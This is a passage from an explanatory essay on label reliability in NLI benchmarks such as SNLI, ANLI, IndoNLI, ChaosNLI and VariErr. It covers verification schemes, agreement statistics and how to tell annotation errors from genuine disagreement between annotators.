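Adversarial NLI gives SNLI's kappa of 0.70 and its 85.8% agreement with the writer for comparison. ANLI's labels look about as reliable as SNLI's on these measures, but ANLI's kappas cover only the development and test sets. Every pair in those sets had already passed verification, so at least one of its first two verifiers must have agreed with the writer.

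This leaves only two possible patterns among the three votes. Either all three match, or the writer and one verifier match and the other verifier differs. Let *s* be the share of pairs on which all three match. Observed agreement is *s* + (1 − *s*)/3, because one of the three comparisons still matches on the remaining pairs. The three labels are about equally common, so expected agreement is about 1/3. Therefore:

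kappa = (*s* + (1 − *s*)/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = *s*

The kappas are the shares of pairs that the first two verifiers both confirmed (72%, 69% and 68%). The rest needed a third verifier. The table's other column, average agreement with the writer, can be calculated from the same shares. If both verifiers agree with the writer on a share *s* of the pairs and one of them does on the rest, average agreement is (1 + *s*)/2, which gives 86.1%, 84.6% and 83.9%. These match the reported figures exactly, so those figures must also describe pairs that had passed the filter. Even if every pair had needed a third verifier, agreement with the writer would still have been 50%, with a kappa of 0.

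In round 1, the verifiers confirmed 62% of the pairs that fooled the model. If 72% of those were unanimous, as in the development and test sets, the first two verifiers both agreed with the writer on about 45% of all the pairs that fooled the model. On the rest, at most two of the three votes matched. By this estimate, kappa for all the pairs that fooled the model was at most about 0.45 in round 1 and, by the same calculation, at most about 0.33 in rounds 2 and 3.

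SNLI's kappa of 0.70, by contrast, includes pairs on which the verifiers overruled the writer or reached no majority. A fair comparison would use the figures for ANLI's whole pool, which are much lower. This is expected, because ANLI's writers were trying to produce difficult sentences, and selecting pairs on which the model disagreed with the writer raised the share of bad labels. The slight fall in ANLI's reported kappas still reflects a real change, since a larger share of the confirmed pairs needed a third verifier in the later rounds.

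### What a linguist found in the verified pairs

The linguist who tagged all 3,200 development pairs for Williams and colleagues also had to judge whether each gold label was right. To develop the tags, three researchers independently read pairs from the first round and listed the types of inference they found, then merged their lists under five broad headings that Nie and colleagues had used. A pair can have tags from several headings.

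| Group of tags | What it covers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical | quantities, dates, ages, counting | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | word meanings, negation, comparisons, cause and effect, idioms | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference | names, family relations, different expressions for one thing | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky | sentence structure, implied meanings, exhaustive readings, wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
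| Reasoning | outside facts, plausibility, parts and wholes | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

The mix partly reflects the models' weaknesses. Writers in the first round found that the model often misjudged pairs involving numbers. The later models had trained on those pairs, and numerical inferences became rarer. But the contexts also changed. The first two rounds used Wikipedia passages, which are full of dates, while the third added fiction, news and instructions.

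A sixth group, called "imperfections", covers spelling mistakes, wrong labels and pairs that could reasonably have more than one label. The linguist judged the gold label wrong on 3.3% of the pairs in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3, or about 84 pairs in total. Only about 14 of those had contradiction as their gold label. The share of ambiguous pairs was also about 3%, according to the first version of the study.

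In one of the pairs with a wrong label, the context gives the dates of the American judge Albert Levitt as 1887 to 1968, but according to the hypothesis he died in the summer of 1978. The model correctly answered contradiction, but the pair counts as one of its confirmed failures because the gold label is neutral. At least two verifiers must have missed the date or decided that it didn't matter.

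In one ambiguous pair, the context describes *Henry V* as a 2012 television film, and the hypothesis is that the film is seven years old "this year". The label could be contradiction or neutral, depending on when the annotator reads the pair and which month the film came out.

Some wrong labels will get through even if verifiers are careful. In the earlier calculation, 90 of the apparent errors were real and 90 came from mislabelled pairs. Suppose each verifier independently misjudges whether the target label fits on 10% of pairs. A mislabelled pair passes if both of the first two verifiers misjudge it (1%), or if only one of them does and the third does too (18% × 10% = 1.8%). About 2.5 of the 90 mislabelled pairs would pass, together with about 87.5 of the 90 correctly labelled ones. Nearly 3% of the confirmed labels would then be wrong, which is close to what the linguist found. Real verifiers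 don't err independently, though, because a hypothesis designed to fool a model may fool two people in the same way.

The linguist's figure is also uncertain. A second linguist tagged 300 of the same pairs and marked 17 labels as wrong, while the first had marked 8. Their rate of agreement implies that both objected to only about three of the same labels. The error rate in the sample is therefore about 1% if both linguists must object and about 7% if one objection is enough. The first linguist marked 16 pairs as ambiguous and the second marked 8, again with only about three in common. Williams and colleagues say that such differences typically arise because one linguist noticed a problem that the other missed. If so, the true error rate is probably closer to 7% than to 1%, and the estimates of 2.2% to 3.3% from a single reader are too low.

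Researchers can also check finished labels by having new annotators vote on them. *KLUE* (2021), which introduced a collection of Korean benchmarks, compares its own inference pairs with those in KorNLI, an older dataset translated from English. Four annotators labelled 100 test pairs from each. At least three of them chose the gold label on 95 of KLUE's pairs but on only 56 of KorNLI's. The majority vote differed from the gold label on 26 of KorNLI's pairs and none of KLUE's. A label that is correct for an English pair may be wrong for its Korean translation, so verification has to use the text that models will be tested on.

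### Asking for more votes only where they are needed

SNLI's scheme spends as many votes on the dogs on the couch as on the woman with the umbrella. Mahendra, Aji and colleagues (2021), in *IndoNLI*, describe a cheaper procedure, which they used for an Indonesian benchmark. It works in three stages:

1. Two verifiers label the pair. If both agree with the writer, the label is final.
2. Otherwise a third verifier labels it, and any label with three of the four votes wins.
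3. If there is still no winner, a fourth verifier labels it, and three of the five votes are needed.

The process uses 3N + X + Y labels, including the writers' own, where N is the number of pairs, X is the number that reach the second stage and Y is the number that reach the third. Collecting five labels for every pair would take 5N.

| | Pairs by students | Pairs by experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
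| Pairs checked (N) | 4,489 | 3,008 |
| Reached the second stage (X) | 1,155 | 602 |
| Reached the third stage (Y) | 237 | 188 |
| Labels used | 14,859 | 9,814 |
| Labels needed with five votes each | 22,445 | 15,040 |
| Saving | 33.8% | 34.8% |

The saving is over 40% if one counts only the verifiers' labels, since the writers' labels come with the hypotheses in either case.

Stopping early never changes the gold label, because once a label has three votes, two more votes for another label can't overtake it. 98.0% of the students' pairs and 99.2% of the experts' pairs had a gold label. The majority overruled the writer on 7.4% and 5.2% of them, respectively, which is similar to the rates in SNLI and MultiNLI.

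The procedure loses information about disagreement. On a pair that divides readers 80 to 20, as in the earlier example, three votes are unanimous about half of the time, but five votes only 33% of the time. Many pairs that seem undisputed after the first stage would have received a dissenting vote if more people had labelled them. The share of the students' pairs that passed the first stage (about 74%) is therefore not comparable, as a measure of agreement, with the share of SNLI pairs that were unanimous after five votes (58%). The three-stage method suits projects that only need gold labels, but it is a poor choice for studying how opinions divide.

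Mahendra and colleagues conclude from the experts' higher agreement that the experts' pairs are less ambiguous. That may be true, but the experts were five of the paper's authors. They had designed the task together and probably shared ways of handling borderline cases that the 27 computer science students had to work out for themselves.

The three designs differ in how easily verifiers can overrule a writer.

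| | SNLI and MultiNLI | ANLI | IndoNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifiers per pair | 4 | 2 or 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Verifiers needed to confirm the writer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Verifiers needed to overrule the writer | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Can an overruled pair enter the test set? | yes | no | yes |

If three verifiers chose three different labels for the pair about Marta's brother, ANLI would discard it. IndoNLI would ask a fourth verifier, and if that person chose contradiction, the pair would enter the benchmark with the writer's label. With the same four votes, SNLI's rule would also give the pair the writer's label. The share of pairs a project discards is therefore a poor guide to how many difficult pairs its writers produced.

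### Changing the writers' instructions between rounds

Verification happens after the hypotheses are written, so weak ones have already cost money. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested whether experts could improve the hypotheses earlier, by changing the writers' instructions between collection rounds.

Three groups of crowd workers wrote hypotheses for the same kind of magazine text over five weekly rounds. The first group worked without help from linguists. For the second, linguists examined each week's pairs and changed the task for the following week. The third group worked with the same changes and could also talk to the linguists in a chat room. Each group produced about 3,500 pairs a week, and four verifiers checked 500 of them under SNLI's five-vote rule.

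From the second round on, the linguists banned five to seven words per label each week, choosing words that had come to reveal that label. If writers often use "never" in contradictions, for example, a model can predict the label from that word without using the context. The linguists also offered small bonuses for optional challenges, such as writing a hypothesis that shares no content words with the context or that depends on background knowledge. Writers attempted these challenges for 29% of the pairs in the second group and 21% in the chat group.

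| | No linguists | Linguists | Linguists and chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fleiss' kappa or similar agreement score | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Labels that passed verification | 93.7% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy of a MultiNLI-trained model, round 1 | 84% | 82% | 86% |
| Accuracy of the same model, all five rounds | 87% | 82% | 84% |
| Cost per pair, with linguists' time | $0.38 | $0.50 | $0.60 |

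By the end, a model trained on MultiNLI scored five points lower on the second group's pairs, which were written with linguists' help, than on pairs written without it. Two of those points were already there in the first round, before the linguists had changed anything, and the gap then grew mainly because the pairs written without help became easier.

The new instructions also made labels harder to guess from the hypothesis alone. Models given only the hypotheses improved in all three groups as the training data grew, but less on the data from the two groups with linguists. They did better than chance on all of it, so the hypotheses still contained some clues to the labels.

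Training on the linguists' data did not clearly improve models' performance on ANLI or on kinds of MultiNLI text absent from the training data. The chat room had no measurable effect on the data, although it nearly doubled the linguists' workload. Parrish and colleagues recommend letting experts adjust the instructions during collection, but conclude that the gains are limited to the weaknesses the experts target.

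Parrish and colleagues suggest that agreement was lower in the groups with linguists because harder pairs are also harder to verify. The challenges may also have produced more pairs with debatable labels. In one pair written for the background-knowledge challenge, the context is "In both Britain and America, the term covers nearly everybody." The hypothesis is that the term generally applied to countries on two opposite sides of the world, and the label is entailment. A reader could object that the term applies to people rather than countries, or that Britain and America aren't on opposite sides of the world. Parrish and colleagues checked samples from all three groups and found them about equally free of wrong labels, but they didn't publish an error rate.

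The rules on pay and dismissal may also have affected the results. In every group, writers who produced enough pairs earned an extra $5 a week if verifiers upheld at least 95% of their labels. Verifiers risked losing the job if they matched the gold label less than 70% of the time. Such rules discourage careless work, but they also encourage writers to avoid borderline cases and verifiers to vote as they expect others to.

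### When a language model writes the pairs

Language models can now write hypotheses much faster than people can check them. To build a dataset about Japanese particles with meanings such as "only" and "even", *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) started from 1,041 base pairs that already had gold labels and used a language model to generate variants of each.

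The researchers then randomly picked two variants of each base pair and had three native speakers without linguistic training label them. Besides the three usual labels, the speakers could choose "invalid" for sentences that were ungrammatical or made no sense. If the majority gave both variants the base pair's gold label, all the variants of that pair stayed in the dataset. Otherwise, they discarded the base pair and all its variants rather than relabelling them.

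The finished dataset has 5,737 pairs, and at most 2,082 of them went to the speakers. The rest were kept because two related pairs passed. This protects against some kinds of language model mistakes better than others. If the model misinterprets a base pair and gets all its variants wrong, checking two of them will probably reveal the problem. But if it gets one variant in ten wrong at random, about 10% of the unchecked variants in the dataset will still be wrong, however carefully the speakers judged the two they saw.

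## Whether disagreement disappears when more people vote

Benchmark makers add verifiers in the hope that more votes will bring the majority closer to the correct label. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Each pair has exactly one correct label.
2. Every annotator is more likely to choose that label than any other.
3. Annotators make their mistakes independently of one another.

If all three are true, the label with the most votes in a large enough panel is almost certain to be correct. The Marquis de Condorcet proved this in 1785 for votes between two options. For example, if each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority of a five-person panel is right 94% of the time.

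More votes can be expected to settle on the correct label if the pair has one correct label, each annotator is more likely than not to choose it, and annotators make their mistakes independently. Mistakes are not independent when a sentence misleads many readers in the same way. If it misleads most of them, the second condition fails too, and extra votes make the wrong label more likely to win. The first condition matters most, because without it there is no correct label for the votes to converge on. It is also hard to test by counting labels, since a lasting 60–40 split could mean that readers understand the pair in two reasonable ways, or that one label is correct and 40% of readers get it wrong.

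### What a panel of five can settle

Suppose that 60% of all possible annotators favour entailment for a pair and 40% favour neutral. A panel of five returns neutral if at least three of its members come from the 40%. The probability of that is:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317

Almost a third of such panels would therefore choose the less popular label. The table shows how often this happens for other splits and panel sizes, leaving out ties.

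| Share favouring the more popular label | Panel of 5 | Panel of 25 | Panel of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 41% | 31% | 13% |
| 60% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 70% | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If annotators in general split 60–40 between two labels, a panel of 100 will nearly always find the more popular one. But about 40 of its members will still vote for the other label, and the majority label doesn't explain why.

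Measuring how divided annotators are also takes more votes than most benchmarks collect. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) took pairs with 100 votes each, drew small random samples of each pair's votes, and compared the entropy of the sample with the entropy of all 100. The correlation was 0.44 with three votes, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with twenty.

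### Ratings that form two groups

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested the first premise by replacing the three labels with a slider. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and showed each pair to 50 crowd workers, who rated how likely the hypothesis was, from definitely not true to definitely true. After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each worker's ratings, because some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

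If a pair has one true answer and people miss it by random amounts, the ratings should form a single bell curve, though a wider one for a hard pair. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine any number of them. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings they had set aside. They used held-out ratings because extra curves can always be made to fit existing ratings, but a second peak that arose by chance would not reappear in new ones.

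One curve was enough to describe the ratings for most pairs. Where the one-curve and several-curve models differed, the several-curve model nearly always predicted ratings better. In 20% of the pairs, a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings, and a third was rarely important. In one such pair, the disagreement was about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

The true share of pairs with two answers may be somewhat lower than 20%. Two bell curves also fit a single lopsided peak better than one curve does, and a slider with fixed ends can produce lopsided peaks when many people choose ratings near one end.

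Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether raters disagreed because they had too little context and filled in the gaps differently. Using 300 pairs of related words, raters compared the words alone, then sentences containing them, then a full paragraph with a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Raters who saw only "boating" and "picnicking" mostly agreed that one may or may not imply the other. When given a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, raters split into a large group near contradiction and a smaller one near neutral.

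Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain the higher variance. Tiredness is less likely to explain the separate groups. The advantage of the model with several curves also grew from words to sentences, but not from sentences to paragraphs.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) had the same five people judge the hypotheses of 225 SNLI pairs with a neutral gold label, first against the caption and later against the photo it describes. Disagreement fell on 63 pairs and rose on 85, though with five votes per pair, many of these changes are probably due to chance. There was no sign that disagreement fell overall, as average entropy went from 0.47 to 0.54, which is not a statistically significant change.

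### A hundred labels per pair

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) ran the largest test with ordinary labels in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, or 464,500 in total. The items include 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MultiNLI pairs. The rest belong to a related task in which annotators choose the better of two explanations for an event. For each SNLI and MultiNLI pair, exactly three of the five original voters had chosen the gold label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues later took the 500 pairs for their review round from ChaosNLI.

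For 200 pairs from each source, a second panel of 100 different people voted as well.

| | SNLI pairs | MultiNLI pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New majority differs from old gold label | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Second panel's majority matches old gold label | 77.5% | 66% |
| Second panel's majority matches first panel's | 94% | 86% |

(The paper's introduction puts the first SNLI figure at 20%, apparently by mistake.)

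The old labels were unreliable mainly because they came from 3–2 votes. If a share *p* of annotators favour one label and the rest favour another, five votes will split 3–2 for the first label with probability 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² and 3–2 for the second with probability 10*p*²(1 − *p*)³. The ratio of these probabilities is *p* to 1 − *p*, so when annotators are divided 65–35 on a pair, 35% of 3–2 votes favour the less popular label.

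That is close to the situation in ChaosNLI. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) examined a sample of 450 of its MultiNLI pairs, in which the leading label had about 65 of the 100 votes on average. If the other votes all went to one label, about 35% of the old gold labels would change by chance, and fewer would change if those votes were spread over two labels. The observed rate of 31.8% is therefore no evidence that the original annotators were careless.

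Some label changes are harder to explain by chance. One SNLI caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the five original votes were for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones were for neutral. Across SNLI, the number of pairs with a neutral majority rose from 677 to 813, while in MultiNLI the number with an entailment majority rose from 513 to 741. Chance errors would partly cancel out, so the two groups of annotators may also have applied somewhat different standards.

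More votes did not produce a consensus. Only 289 of the 1,599 MultiNLI pairs had a label with more than 80 votes, and in 604 no label reached 60. Nie and colleagues sorted the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs by entropy into five groups of equal size. Entropy in the group with the most agreement went up to 0.66 bits, about the entropy of an 83–17 split. In the most divided group it started at 1.21 bits, which requires every label to get at least five votes in 100.

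The second panel reproduced these splits as well as the most common labels. The average distance between the two panels' label distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MultiNLI. By a rough calculation, two random samples of 100 people from the same population would differ by about that much.

Annotators may sometimes choose different labels even though they share the same judgment. In a MultiNLI pair that Jiang and de Marneffe discuss, someone calls something absurd and Sir James nods. The hypothesis that Sir James thinks it's absurd got 63 votes for entailment and 35 for neutral. Perhaps every annotator considered the hypothesis likely but not certain, and they differed only in which label they chose for "likely". If they rated it on a slider, their ratings would form one cluster. ChaosNLI's label counts can't distinguish these cases from pairs that people understand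 differently.

### A true label that loses the vote

A researcher can accept that every pair has one correct label and still reject majority voting. Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues argue in *More Labels or Cases?* (2024) that each SNLI pair has a true label because its writer had one in mind. They used the votes on ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs to estimate how annotators vote when each label is the true one.

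| True label | Votes for entailment | Votes for neutral | Votes for contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| Neutral | 14% | 79% | 7% |
| Contradiction | 3% | 31% | 66% |

Suppose a pair gets 60 votes for neutral, 40 for contradiction and none for entailment. A truly neutral pair should get only about 7 votes for contradiction and about 14 for entailment. The true label is therefore more likely to be contradiction, even though neutral got the most votes. The model assigns another label to 16.7% of the pairs on which neutral had the most votes. Its estimates were unstable when Gruber and colleagues used only five votes per pair and fairly stable with 25.

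The model's weak point is its assumption that each pair has a true label, because a sentence may not do what its writer intended. The model also assumes that pairs with the same true label differ in their votes only by chance. A true entailment should then get between 64 and 82 entailment votes out of 100. Real pairs vary much more. A caption about a boy selling fruit from a street cart got 90 entailment votes for the hypothesis "A boy is a street vendor." For a caption about a person gliding with a huge parachute, the hypothesis that the person is "falling to safety" split the panel evenly between entailment and neutral. Neither result fits any row of the table well.

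### Pairs selected for disagreement

ChaosNLI covers only pairs chosen because they had already divided annotators, so its rates don't apply to NLI data in general. These pairs make up about 15% of the SNLI development set and 16% of MultiNLI's. The changed labels amount to 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. Those figures are minimums, since nobody collected 100 votes on the pairs where four or five of the original voters had agreed.

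Nie and colleagues ran a small pilot on 100 SNLI pairs with five matching votes, collecting 50 new labels for each pair. The average entropy of the new labels was 0.31, equivalent to a split of about 94 to 6, compared with 0.80, or about 76 to 24, for the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. A unanimous vote of five is therefore a fairly good sign that a larger panel would also agree.

The selection of pairs doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski didn't choose their pairs for low agreement, but a fifth of the pairs had a substantial second group of ratings. Some of their sources contain hypotheses that researchers generated from templates, so the rate may be different for SNLI or MultiNLI alone.

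### Careless workers

Crowd workers earn more per hour if they read less carefully. ChaosNLI's makers could not use agreement to catch careless workers, because they wanted to study disagreement. Instead they assembled a set of easy check pairs, on each of which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had chosen the same label, and used them at three stages:

- New workers had to label five check pairs correctly before starting. About 40% failed. Someone clicking at random would pass once in 243 attempts.
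- Those who passed labelled 10 to 12 more with feedback and had to get at least 75% right.
- During the real work, about one pair in ten was a hidden check. Workers who fell below 75% or made four mistakes in a row could not continue.

Workers' accuracy on the check pairs settled at around 92%. If they made mistakes equally often on every pair, a panel of 100 would cast about eight wrong votes, and almost never more than 20, so random mistakes can't explain a minority of 40.

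The controls rule out random clicking and complete misunderstanding of the task, but the check pairs were easy, so workers could still have misread difficult sentences. The median time per pair was about 10 seconds for SNLI and 13 for MultiNLI, which is not long for a complicated passage.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used a different filter, removing 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's. This catches careless workers, but it can also remove careful ones with unusual views, so it is more likely to hide real disagreement than to create false disagreement.

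Confidence ratings in the study by Riedler and colleagues also suggest that dissenting voters were not mostly guessing. Annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 6. When judging captions, they averaged 5.39 on pairs with unanimous votes and 4.67 on pairs that split 3–2. Most of these annotators did not think they were guessing, although people can be confident and wrong.

### Questions the instructions left open

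Careful annotators can also disagree because they interpret the task differently, and such disagreement will reappear in every new panel given the same instructions. ChaosNLI's workers had to decide whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the context. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) points out that the instructions didn't tell workers to assume that both sentences describe the same situation.

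In one SNLI pair, the context describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis is that a man is driving down a lonely road. All five original annotators chose contradiction, but, as with the two sunken boats, the label would probably be neutral if the two sentences described separate events. Chen and colleagues examined 500 SNLI pairs and 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and found it unclear whether the two sentences referred to the same things in about 47% and 46% of them, respectively.

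To see whether this causes disagreement, they calculated the correlation across pairs between the number of votes for one label and the number for another. They mistakenly treat a correlation of −1 as perfect agreement on the distinction between the two labels. If three pairs split 40–60, 50–50 and 60–40 between neutral and contradiction, the correlation is −1 although annotators disagree about every pair. A strong negative correlation instead shows that votes move between those two labels. For neutral and contradiction in SNLI, it was −0.61 when the reference was unclear and −0.23 when it was clear. This is what one would expect if some annotators assumed a shared scene and others didn't, so the figures still support Chen and colleagues' suspicion.

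Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's instructions had a similar gap. Raters had to say how likely it was that the second sentence "is also true, describes the same scenario, or expresses the same opinion". These are different questions, since two captions can easily describe the same scene without one making the other true. Some of the double peaks may therefore come from raters who answered different questions.

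Jiang and de Marneffe traced possible disagreement in about 100 of their 450 pairs to gaps in the guidelines. Most of these cases concerned shared reference, but in 15 pairs the hypothesis was a question, which can't be true or false. For the context "Where is art?" and the hypothesis "What is the place of virtue?", 59 annotators chose neutral and 40 chose contradiction. Another 100 votes wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the guidelines don't define either label for such a pair.

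*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that researchers should treat disagreement in NLI as a sign that several interpretations coexist, and build models that represent them. This fits the parachute pair, because readers can reasonably differ over whether gliding counts as falling to safety. The 40 votes for contradiction on the pair about art and virtue are more likely to be guesses about what the task required.

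## How to tell a mistaken label from a second valid one

When annotators disagree about a pair, each may have a good reason, or one of them may have made a mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues call a label an annotation error if the annotator chose it for an invalid reason. Examples of such reasons in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) include carelessness, misunderstood instructions and faults in the labelling software. If annotators choose different labels for valid reasons, the result is human label variation. Benchmark makers need to distinguish the two because they should remove only the errors. If they remove a valid label, models will be marked wrong for an answer that careful readers also give.

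Vote counts alone can't show whether a rare label is a mistake or a second valid label. Jiang and de Marneffe discuss a pair from ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per pair. In the context, 58% of a hospital company's beds are empty. The hypothesis repeats this and adds "said the report". Of the 100 annotators, 97 chose entailment and three chose neutral. The context doesn't mention a report, so by the strict standard the three were right, and anyone who deleted rare labels as probable errors would delete the votes of the most careful annotators. But three slips would have produced the same count, so telling the two cases apart requires finding out why the annotators chose their labels.

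### Annotators review their own reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed VariErr to tell mistaken labels from valid alternatives. Weber-Genzel and three master's students in computational linguistics labelled 500 pairs and explained their labels, then reviewed the labels and explanations at least a month later. In the first round, each annotator spent about 26 hours, or three minutes per pair. Annotators could answer "I don't know" instead of choosing a label. They did so 331 times, and the second round excluded those answers.

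In that round, the four annotators saw all the explanations for a pair together and accepted or rejected each one, or answered "I don't know". Each annotator judged all 1,933 explanations, for a total of 7,732 judgments that took about 28 seconds each.

An explanation passes self-validation if its own author answers yes, and peer validation if at least two of the other three annotators do. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of its explanations passes self-validation.

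In one pair, the context is about preprints, a kind of newspaper insert. Their price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". The hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

| Label | Explanation | Author | Accepted by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| entailment | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." | annotator 4 | nobody |
| neutral | The context gives only the lowest price, not the highest. | annotator 1 | all four |
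| neutral | The context doesn't give a maximum price. | annotator 3 | all four |
| contradiction | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." | annotator 2 | annotators 3 and 4 |

Annotator 4 may have confused cents with dollars, and withdrew the label. Annotator 2 also rejected their own explanation, perhaps after noticing that "as low as" sets no upper limit. Contradiction therefore counts as an error, although two other annotators accepted the argument for it. A rule based on peer validation would have kept both contradiction and neutral.

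Some errors are easier to spot. For a context about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator justified the label entailment by writing that "both premise and hypothesis suggest that the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the explanation probably belonged to another pair. All four annotators rejected it.

### Rejected explanations, rejected labels and affected pairs

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count errors in three ways, and a pair from their appendix shows how the counts differ. In the context, students of human misery can "savor" its sadness, and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. One annotator chose contradiction because "savor means to understand", but later rejected that explanation. Two chose neutral, and one of them later rejected their own explanation while the other stood by theirs. The fourth chose entailment and stood by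 it. The pair therefore has two rejected explanations but only one rejected label, contradiction, and it keeps both entailment and neutral.

| | First round | After self-validation | After peer validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Labels (each counted once per pair) | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Average labels per pair | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

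Annotators failed to confirm 221 of their own explanations (11%), which removed 129 labels (15%). Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs (38%). These must be the pairs with at least one rejected explanation, because removing 129 labels can affect at most 129 pairs. The 38% is therefore not the share of pairs with a mistaken label.

Annotators withdrew 25% of the contradiction labels and 20% of the entailment labels, but only 6% of the neutral ones. Neutral labels are easier to defend because annotators often need only point out something that the context doesn't mention.

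### How far to trust the second round

The rise in alpha is weak evidence that the rejected labels were errors, because removing minority labels raises agreement whether they are right or wrong. Of the six invented pairs used earlier to calculate kappa, two each had a single dissenting vote. Deleting those two votes raises alpha from 0.44 to 0.73.

Annotators may also have rejected their own explanations without finding a mistake in them. They saw the rival explanations while judging their own. A good argument may have persuaded them, as the method is meant to allow, but some may have given in because the others had agreed on another label. Anonymity hides who wrote an explanation but not how many people chose each label.

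Separating these effects would have required some annotators to judge their own explanations without seeing the others. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) made this comparison with language models, which scored their own explanations. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave its explanations an average score of 0.85 out of 1 when given them one at a time, and 0.65 when given all its explanations for a pair together. People may react differently, but the result shows that how good an explanation seems can depend on the other explanations shown with it.

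Some annotators may have changed their minds. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

There were also only four judges, and they had similar training. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) lists them as three Chinese students and a German postdoc. If English was their second language, they may have made some mistakes that native speakers wouldn't, such as the one about "savor".

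The judges also differed in strictness. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) modelled which of their own explanations annotators rejected, and found that rejection depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the pair. Their estimates imply that a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own explanations, one who is a standard deviation stricter rejects 21%, and one who is a standard deviation more lenient rejects 2%. These figures are rough because there were four annotators.

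When Chew and colleagues looked at all the judgments together, the four annotators' explanations had similar chances of acceptance, which suggests that the stricter annotators had not made many more mistakes than the others in the first round. But the judges differed widely in how readily they accepted explanations, so the same mistake could count as an error if one annotator made it and as variation if another did.

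One of Chew and colleagues' findings is evidence against conformity as the main cause. On pairs the researchers classed as ambiguous, the odds that annotators would reject their own explanations were about a third lower than on other pairs. If annotators had mostly been giving in to the others, one would expect more rejections where opinions differed. However, the researchers derived their measure of ambiguity from the annotations themselves, so it isn't independent of the rejections. Sentence length and shared words explained little. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) examines the same question for formal features of meaning.

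*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) cites evidence that people are biased against explanations for labels they disagree with, which is a problem for peer validation. The alpha of 0.69 may therefore partly reflect judges favouring explanations for the labels they had already chosen.

Zuo and colleagues also tested the rejected labels by training two small language models to predict the label distributions in ChaosNLI, once with all of VariErr's first-round labels and once without those that annotators had withdrawn. Removing the withdrawn labels moved the predictions further from the votes of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators. The average KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 if they are identical, rose from about 0.17 to 0.25 for both models. Removing errors should have lowered it. This doesn't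 prove that the withdrawn labels were valid, because crowd workers may make the same mistakes. The training also gave equal weight to all the labels left on a pair, so removing one could make a pair seem undisputed when annotators had disagreed about it.

The better evidence in VariErr is the labels that annotators kept after self-validation. The annotators had taken a break of at least a month, read the arguments for other labels and had a chance to withdraw their own, yet 749 labels remained on 500 pairs. Since a pair can have at most three labels, at least 125 pairs (25%) must have kept two or more. Under peer validation, the minimum is 71 pairs (14%). The share would be lower in ordinary NLI data, because all the pairs came from ChaosNLI.

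A few of the surviving labels are probably wrong, because the second round catches only mistakes that annotators recognise in their own labels. In one context, someone steps across a threshold and "Tommy brought the picture down with terrific force on his head". The hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his own head. Three annotators chose entailment and stood by it, although the more natural reading is that Tommy hit somebody who was coming in. One of the three considered this reading and also chose neutral. The fourth annotator rejected every explanation for the pair, including their own.

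### Ten sources of disagreement

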